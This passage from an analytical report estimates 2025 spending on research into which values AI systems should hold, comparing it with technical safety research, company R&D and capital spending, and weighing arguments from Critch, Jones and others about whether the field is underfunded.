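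Silva and Oduro also give each paper a main topic, so it is possible to make a rough version of the three counts:

| Topic | Papers | Smallest count it belongs in |
|---|---|---|
| Normative and philosophical foundations | 313 | Narrow |
| Participatory and community-centred design | 94 | Broad, perhaps narrow |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | Middle |
| AI welfare | 1 | Middle |
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | Broad |
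| Regulation and standards | 140 | Broad |
| Privacy | 949 | None, usually |
| Alignment training | 398 | None, mostly |

The narrow count is 313 papers, or 407 with participatory design, which is about half a per cent of the papers the ten conferences accepted. The broad count, which includes some smaller topics not in the table, is about 3,300 papers, or 4.8 per cent.

The broad count is 8 to 11 times the narrow one by number of papers, and was 16 to 39 times as large by value in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants. Narrow work therefore looks larger relative to broad work when measured by papers than by money. This could be because philosophy papers are cheap to produce. The fund also pays for a lot of policy work that is never presented at a conference, which would widen the gap too.

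The figure of 313 could be too high or too low. The topic may include philosophy that has little to do with how an AI system should behave, such as work on what makes an explanation fair. It also leaves out values work that Silva and Oduro classed as safety, such as a study of whose preferences a company should train on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, suggest there is a fair amount of such work. One of them categorised 3,550 ethics and safety papers by hand, and they call the shared interest in learning human values and preferences perhaps the most striking overlap between the two fields. Their collection can't give a better estimate of the share, because they gathered the two sets of papers separately and the near-equal sizes (1,770 and 1,780) only reflect where they looked.

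### How many people work on AI safety

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimates that AI safety has about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and campaigning. McAleese made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications.

About 110 of these people work at large AI companies: 40 each at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Several readers thought the company figures were too low. Another reader pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years had kept rising as more organisations became known, and inferred that the current technical figure might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent.

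Values work is nearly impossible to pick out in McAleese's list because most organisations get a single category. All 40 people it lists at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, even any who helped to write Claude's constitution. The category "value learning" contains one organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, with three people. Adding the groups that study cooperation between AI systems or train models to care about animals brings the middle count to 22 people, or 2 per cent of the total. This is near the low end of the middle count's share of safety funders' money, 1.4 to 8.5 per cent. The true share of people is probably higher, because the list omits the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Cooperative AI Foundation and nearly all university philosophers.

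The headcount is more useful for checking the safety funders' total. Excluding the large companies and about 135 people at government bodies leaves about 850 people. Assuming each costs $200,000 a year, they cost $170 million a year in total. According to Manifund's table, funders gave $566 million in 2025. Even if McAleese missed half the people, staff would account for only $340 million of that. The rest presumably went on computing power, training programmes, other catastrophic risks and, above all, work in later years, since many of the grants run for two or three years.

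The curve McAleese fitted to the data shows the number of technical staff growing by about 21 per cent a year, while funders with figures for both years gave about 85 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024. However, the curve understates recent growth in staff because it uses each organisation's present number of staff for every year the organisation has existed.

### Company money in universities

It is hard to tell from a paper or a staff list who paid for the work. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, most of the computer science professors whose funding could be traced had taken money from large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this money can sway institutions as well as individuals, which matters because governments rely on academics for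 advice about AI. Conferences also depend on these companies. VentureBeat noted in its report on the study that FAccT had never had a year without their funding.

The study counts a professor who once accepted $10,000 for travel the same as one whose whole laboratory runs on company grants, so the share of professors with company funding can't be converted into a share of money. It does suggest that companies were funding academic research through many small channels that no list of AI grants covers. Abdalla and Abdalla also proposed separating AI ethics from computer science, as bioethics is separate from medicine, to protect its independence. Separate departments would also have separate budgets, which would make the spending much easier to count.

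Acknowledgements in papers are a more direct source. A search of about 2,300 safety papers from three machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 linked only about 600 to any name on a prepared list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, even though the list included the big AI companies. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120. In 2026 alone, 16 per cent of papers had a link. Most safety research at these conferences therefore seems to come from people outside the community Manifund's table covers. This is probably even more true of values research, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of different funders on the two fields as an open question.

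### From papers to dollars

The simplest way to convert papers into money is:

yearly spending = papers a year × full cost of one paper

In Silva and Oduro's data, 7.4 per cent of ethics papers are on normative and philosophical foundations. If that share held in 2025, about 90 of that year's 1,213 ethics papers were on that topic. Suppose a philosopher costs a university $150,000 a year, spends half her time on research, and finishes two papers a year. Each paper would then cost $37,500, and the 90 papers about $3.4 million.

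The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed cost of a paper. Dividing the funders' $566 million by the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 gives about $440,000 a paper, or $40 million for the 90 papers in the narrow count. That is nearly twelve times the estimate based on philosophy, but the $440,000 includes spending on chips and on a great deal of work that never becomes a conference paper.

Even the lower figure, $3.4 million, is difficult to compare with the grant lists. Universities pay philosophers out of tuition fees and general public funding, whatever they write about, so their salaries don't appear in any list of AI grants. If some also have grants for this work, adding the $3.4 million to the grants would count some of the money twice. The figure also covers only ten conferences, and most philosophers and lawyers publish elsewhere. If journals carried two such papers for every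 one at a conference, there would be 270 papers a year, at a cost of about $10 million.

The conversion doesn't work at all for companies. The previous section's central estimate is that four companies spend $14 million a year on people who write constitutions and decide whose views those documents should reflect. The formula puts the cost of that work at zero because constitutions are not conference papers.

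Companies also choose which of their research to publish. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 includes Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, with 93 articles. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, although both employ many safety researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers on generative AI from companies and universities, and found that only the academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. An estimate based only on papers would put the companies' spending on deciding how their models should behave close to zero.

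## A combined estimate and what it is compared with

The latest year with enough records for an estimate is 2025, because most funders' figures for 2026 are still targets. The table shows the total that companies, donors and public bodies spent that year under each of the three nested counts, in millions of dollars.

| Who pays | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2.5 to 70 | 5.3 to 245 | 13 to 595 |
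| Foundations and other donors | 0.4 to 10 | 8 to 49 | 112 to 287 |
| Governments and universities | 3.4 to 10 | 3.4 to 10 | 8 to 35 |
| **Total** | **6 to 90** | **17 to 304** | **133 to 917** |

The company figures are staff costs. They combine team sizes that journalists reported in late 2025 with the cost of a researcher in 2026, so they are probably a little high for 2025. The donors' figures are the range for the AI safety funders plus up to $2 million for other grants, such as those from OpenAI for research on AI morality and from the John Templeton Foundation for chatbots that improve people's character.

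In the last row, the narrow figures are almost entirely the salaries of university philosophers, estimated from paper counts at $3.4 million to $10 million. The broad figures also include the American and British programmes on the ethics and social effects of technology and, at the high end, $16 million for fairness research at the US National Science Foundation. They exclude what universities pay people to write about fairness or regulation. Silva and Oduro found about 3,300 broad papers over six years, which at $37,500 per paper would add about $20 million a year. No row includes Chinese spending.

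The high figures are very unlikely to all be right, and so are the low ones. The company row has central estimates of $14 million for the narrow count, $48 million for the middle count and $117 million for the broad count. For the other two rows, a reasonable midpoint is the geometric mean of the low and high figures, which is the same multiple away from both. Adding the three rows gives central totals of about $22 million, $74 million and $313 million. Companies pay nearly two-thirds of the narrow total, and donors pay more than half of the broad one.

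The large programmes that began too late to count towards 2025 will mostly raise the broad count. In a typical year, Humanity AI, the Schmidt humanities institute and Templeton's intelligence programme would together add between $45 million and $102 million to that count, and Anthropic's economic research fund would add another $40 million to $67 million. They would add between nothing and $13.5 million to the narrow count.

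### Counting each dollar once

Several organisations in these records pass on one another's money, so the table counts each sum only once, at the first funder that has its own figure.

This rule removes the Cooperative AI Foundation, because its original money came from Macroscopic and its newer fund belongs to 2026. Including it would have raised the low total for the middle count from $17 million to $22 million. The rule also excludes funding announced by recipients, such as the $30 million announced by the safety group FAR.AI. OpenAI's grant to Duke University appears in the records of both the company and its non-profit, but the table counts it only in the donors' row.

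The table leaves out Britain's Alignment Project because its first grants came in 2026. It would have been the hardest case because it mixes public and private money. Anyone who repeats the exercise for 2026 will have to subtract the private contributions from either the British total or the contributors' own figures to avoid counting them twice.

Some overlap remains, such as any grants from Longview and Macroscopic's joint call on digital sentience that appear in both totals. The overlap from that call can't exceed what Longview's whole digital sentience fund gave, probably $6 million at most, and it barely affects the narrow count. Some university philosophers may also have grants from the donors in the table, but in the narrow count this overlap can't exceed the donors' total giving, which was at most $10 million.

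### Which assumptions matter most

The choice of definition affects the total more than any estimate does, since the central total is fourteen times as large for the broad count as for the narrow one. The next table shows how many millions of dollars the total changes by within a single count when one assumption goes from its lowest to its highest value and the others stay at their central values.

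| Assumption | Narrow total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of company staff who count | 13 to 42 | 222 to 488 |
| Full cost of one of them | 14 to 36 | 251 to 434 |
| Share of donors' money that counts | 20 to 30 | 245 to 421 |
| Government and university spending | 19 to 26 | 304 to 331 |
| Length of donors' grants | 21 to 22 | 243 to 313 |

The number of company staff comes first in both columns and has the least evidence behind it. The narrow count assumes 16 people at four companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic each published how many people write their models' guidelines and decide whose views to consult, that would improve the narrow total more than perfectly sorting every grant in the safety funders' lists.

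The last row adjusts for grants that pay for several years of work. Among funders with figures for both years, giving in 2024 was about 54 per cent of giving in 2025. If every grant lasts two years and starts in January, half of the 2024 commitments and half of the 2025 commitments pay for work in 2025, which comes to 77 per cent of the 2025 figure. With three-year grants and the same growth rate from 2023 to 2024, it comes to 61 per cent. The correction hardly changes the narrow total, which includes little donor money, but it could reduce the broad total by $70 million.

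The table uses the lower cost for a philosophy paper. At the average cost of an AI safety paper, the narrow total would rise from $22 million to about $56 million.

### Technical safety and capabilities

Comparing these totals with spending on capabilities requires figures for the same year. Epoch AI reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, which means it spent about $17 billion in 2025. For Anthropic, Sacra gives $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, an average of about $1.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If its spending in the last quarter of 2025 was about midway between those quarterly figures, it spent about $7 billion in 2025, and the two companies together spent about $24 billion.

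Anthropic spent about 9 per cent more on research and development than on computing in the first half of 2026. If the ratio was the same in 2025, it spent about $7.6 billion on research and development that year.

No one publishes a full total for technical safety research either. A low estimate for 2025 is $190 million, which combines the $157 million that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted with the older figure of $32 million for the safety teams of four companies. A high estimate starts with the $456 million from safety funders that the low figure for the broad count excludes, although some of that money went to training and to other catastrophic risks. It then adds $102 million for the same company teams at current costs.

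Computing power makes the biggest difference to the high estimate. According to Gan, at least 62 per cent of Anthropic's computing expense in 2025 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and about half of OpenAI's went to research. If safety accounted for 6 per cent of that computing at both companies, the share Anthropic estimated for its own research computing in one week of July 2026, it cost them about $760 million, which brings the high estimate to $1.3 billion.

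The next table divides the central totals for the three counts by each of these figures.

| Compared with | Amount in 2025 | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research, low | $190 million | 12% | 39% | 165% |
| Technical safety research, high | $1.3 billion | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| Anthropic's research and development | $7.6 billion | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power | $24 billion | 0.09% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
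| Capital spending of four technology companies | $410 billion | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The same estimates can make the field look well or poorly funded, depending on the comparison. By these estimates, spending on AI and society is 65 per cent higher than spending on technical safety, but only one dollar goes to deciding what values AI should hold for every $20,000 the technology industry invests.

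Even with the narrow count throughout, changing the denominator from Anthropic's research expense to capital spending changes the ratio 54-fold, while the lowest and highest narrow totals differ fifteenfold. A published ratio can therefore depend more on the choice of denominator than on how accurately the numerator is measured.

The share also depends on which year's research and development spending is used. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research and development costs $19.5 billion a year. The narrow total for 2025 is 0.1 per cent of that figure, about a third of the share in the table, even though the estimate of spending on values is the same.

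The third row also divides the spending of a whole field by the budget of one company. A fairer comparison uses two numbers from the same company. The central estimate of spending on the people who write Anthropic's constitution, $3.4 million a year, is about 0.02 per cent of $19.5 billion, or one dollar in 5,700.

### Why capital spending is a poor comparison

Capital spending is what a company spends on long-lasting assets, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on it in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Capital spending figures are the largest in most discussions of AI money, so spending on values research looks smallest when compared with them.

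Much of this equipment stores people's photographs, runs other companies' websites or answers customers' questions with existing models, work that has little to do with making AI more capable. Epoch AI notes that Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but don't give all of them to their leading AI laboratories. Even the chips that do run advanced AI are largely used to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

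Suppose a company builds a data centre so that its assistant can answer twice as many people. Someone who asks whether to break a promise to her father gets the same reply as before, perhaps a little sooner. The ratio of values research to capital spending has fallen, even though the model is no more capable and there are no new questions about values to answer.

Capital spending is also hard to compare with a year of salaries. A company that pays $10 billion for chips and uses them for five years reports $10 billion of capital spending in the first year and none in the other four, though each year's use costs about $2 billion. When an industry is growing fast, its capital spending in a given year is much higher than the cost of the equipment it uses that year.

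Adding capital spending to the laboratories' computing bills would count some chips twice. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which report buying them as capital spending.

The *Epoch Brief* also finds that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If funding for values research had doubled over the same period, its ratio to capital spending would have halved even as the number of researchers grew. A laboratory's own research and development spending is the best of the three totals for comparing the effort companies put into values and capabilities, because it leaves out most of the cost of serving customers and the people who set that budget could move money between the two.

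### Arguments from the size of the stakes

The narrow count is a small fraction of every total for capabilities spending. Some writers take fractions like this as evidence that society spends far too little on this research.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made an early version of the argument in 2017, in *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP*. World output was then about $75 trillion a year, and alignment research received about $9 million. Critch imagined an outsider watching humanity build machines that would soon be cleverer than any person, and asked whether 1 per cent of human effort, or even 0.1 per cent, would seem too much to spend on thinking the change through. At the time, 0.1 per cent of world output was about $75 billion a year, more than 8,000 times what alignment research received.

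Most of the $9 million was for technical work, but the comparison looks just as stark for research on values. The central narrow total of $22 million is 0.00003 per cent of the same $75 trillion. The 0.1 per cent figure is weak because it comes from an intuition about what a sensible species would do, without any account of what the money would buy. Critch also wrote that undirected spending would not solve the problem. Part of the complaint was that several years passed between the big successes in deep learning and the first funding for work on its social effects.

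Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, replaces the intuition with a standard economic model. A person divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction about ten years away. She should keep paying to reduce the risk until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to her as the extra chance of survival. That condition can be written as:

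spending on the risk ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1 per cent. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1 per cent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. Jones chose these numbers to be on the low side.

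In the baseline case of the full model, spending can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national output every year for ten years. When Jones drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best level of spending averaged above 8 per cent and was at least 1 per cent in most cases. Jones placed no value on future generations in any of these results.

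In some cases, though, the best amount is nothing. Jones gives a rough formula that shows why:

share of output = willingness to pay − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years)

In this formula, effectiveness means the fraction of the removable risk that a year's output would remove. In the baseline, willingness to pay is 60 per cent of a year's output, and the second term is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 20 per cent. The difference of 40 per cent is well above the exact answer, because the approximation only works for small amounts. If a year's output removed a sixth of the removable risk, the second term would also be 60 per cent and there would be little point in spending anything. Large stakes alone therefore do not justify a budget, even in a model that gives very large budgets for most inputs.

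The pseudonymous post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) draws a stronger conclusion from these results (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). It converts Jones's 1 to 8 per cent into between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year for the United States, which is 3,000 to 15,000 times the safety funding of a little over $100 million in 2024. The upper figure is a mistake, because $1.5 trillion is about 5 per cent of American output, and 8 per cent would be $2.3 trillion.

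The more serious problem is that the $100 million figure leaves out companies' own safety teams and much of Coefficient Giving's funding. The $290 billion is 220 to 1,500 times the estimated 2025 spending on technical safety research, which is a smaller gap than the one claimed but still enormous.

A commenter on the post objected that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the $10 million at which Jones's model values a life. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing governments, and that American agencies use that figure for American lives. The reply successfully defends the model, because a project can be worth its cost even if a better one exists. But the objection matters to private donors, who can give to those charities instead.

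Jones's method can justify spending more on values research, but it can't show that this field deserves money more than another. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Doubling the $22 million a year in the narrow count would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 150 million. Working out who should decide how AI behaves could easily reduce the risk by that much, but so could many other projects, and no one can measure an effect that small or even be sure of its direction.

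### Arguments from a fixed share

Other people have proposed a rule instead of a calculation. For example, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a *Science* article by Bengio and others that Gan cites, proposes a one-third share for safety and ethical use. If 1 per cent of a third of Anthropic's research budget went to values research, it would come to about $65 million a year at the 2026 rate, three times the central narrow total for all companies, donors and governments combined.

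A rule like this has practical advantages. It commits a company before anyone knows which research will prove useful, and the amount committed grows with the company. But the choice of share reflects a view about priorities, as would choosing half or a tenth instead.

Gan's model gives some idea of what the extra money might achieve. It assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half rises with the square root of the computing power used for safety. If a company raised safety's share of its combined research and safety computing from the level Gan assumes to a third, it would use 3.7 times as much computing power for safety, but in the model it would learn only 46 per cent faster. That could still be well worth paying for if the danger is great.

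At present, nobody could check whether a company was meeting such a target. Anthropic's 6 per cent estimate, for instance, relies on best-effort labels of what its chips were doing. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures such as this one, which would help with checking. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026 includes independent audits of their controls, but according to Gan, the accord doesn't specify an amount of computing power for safety research.

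The best-known precedent for a fixed share is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. The American agencies that paid for much of it set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their yearly genome budgets for research on ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether insurers could use people's genetic test results. The broad total for AI, $313 million, is about 4 per cent of Anthropic's estimated research budget for 2025. That percentage is within the genome project's range, but it is a share of only one company's budget.

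But this compares the work of a whole field with the budget of a single company. Between 3 and 5 per cent of the $24 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on computing power would be $0.7 billion to $1.2 billion, and only the top of the range for the broad count reaches that. The genome programme also covered privacy, discrimination and law, so it resembles the broad count much more than the narrow one. It is not a guide to how much anyone should spend on choosing an AI system's values.

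The genome agencies also controlled both budgets, which were publicly funded. No such body sets the budget for AI. Companies pay for most of the research and decide how much goes to ethics. The cost of AI research is also rising much faster. If computing costs quadruple in a year, an ethics budget set at 3 per cent of them quadruples too, even if the number of ethical questions has not changed.

### Arguments against reading much into a small ratio

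Spending on values research would be small compared with capabilities spending even if the field had all the money it could use, because most of the work needs little computing power. Training the next model can take billions of dollars' worth of chips, but philosophers' salaries don't need to rise in proportion.

Counting people avoids this problem. If each person costs $860,000 at a company, $200,000 at a non-profit and $150,000 as a university philosopher, the central narrow total pays for about 65 full-time people. McAleese counted about 600 people in technical AI safety, so roughly one person works on values for every nine on technical safety. In money, the narrow total is between 2 and 12 per cent of spending on technical safety research.

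A defender of larger budgets can reply that the work uses little computing power partly because the people doing it can't get any. Few philosophers outside the companies can train a leading model on several draft constitutions, so they write papers about what constitutions should contain. If they had the chips, they might well run the experiments. This is a good argument for giving outside researchers access to models, but it doesn't support setting the budget at a fixed proportion of capabilities spending, since a few well-chosen comparisons could be enough.

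Another objection is that the field may lack qualified people, since few understand both moral philosophy and how developers train language models. A share of 3 per cent of Anthropic's research and development would be about $585 million a year, enough to employ 680 people at $860,000 each. That is more than forty times the central estimate of 16 people doing such work at four companies. If funding grew much faster than the number of qualified people, employers would bid up the salaries of those already in the field, and spending would rise with little extra research.

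The supply of people could grow, though. Universities employ many philosophers, political scientists and lawyers who study how groups with conflicting values make decisions, and some of them would move into values research for a secure job. The Alignment Project turned away 41 shortlisted teams. Funding them at the average award would have cost about $24 million, slightly more than the central narrow total. Most of their proposals were presumably technical, so they show only that a neighbouring field had more promising applicants than it could fund. The supply of people would probably limit a sudden tenfold increase in spending on values research much more than a doubling.

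The hardest objection to answer is that more research may achieve little. Philosophers have argued about promises for centuries, and another hundred papers may not settle whether the assistant should tell the daughter to keep her promise. Even if researchers agreed, a company could ignore them. The field could therefore be tiny compared with capabilities research and still have enough money.

Research can be useful even if it doesn't settle the moral question. It can show what people in different countries want an AI assistant to do, or whether users can tell when it is steering them. It can also compare ways of making decisions, which helps when people continue to disagree about the answer. A small improvement could affect millions of conversations at almost no extra cost. The first researchers in a small field can also take the most promising problems, which is some reason to expect good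 returns. But a field may be small because experienced funders looked at it and found little worth paying for, which weakens this reason.

A donor needs to know how much good the next million dollars would do, which none of the ratios measures. Funders already have some of this information in the proposals that reviewers rated highly but the funders could not afford. If funders published how many of those proposals dealt with values and what they would have cost, donors could see whether good work is going unfunded.
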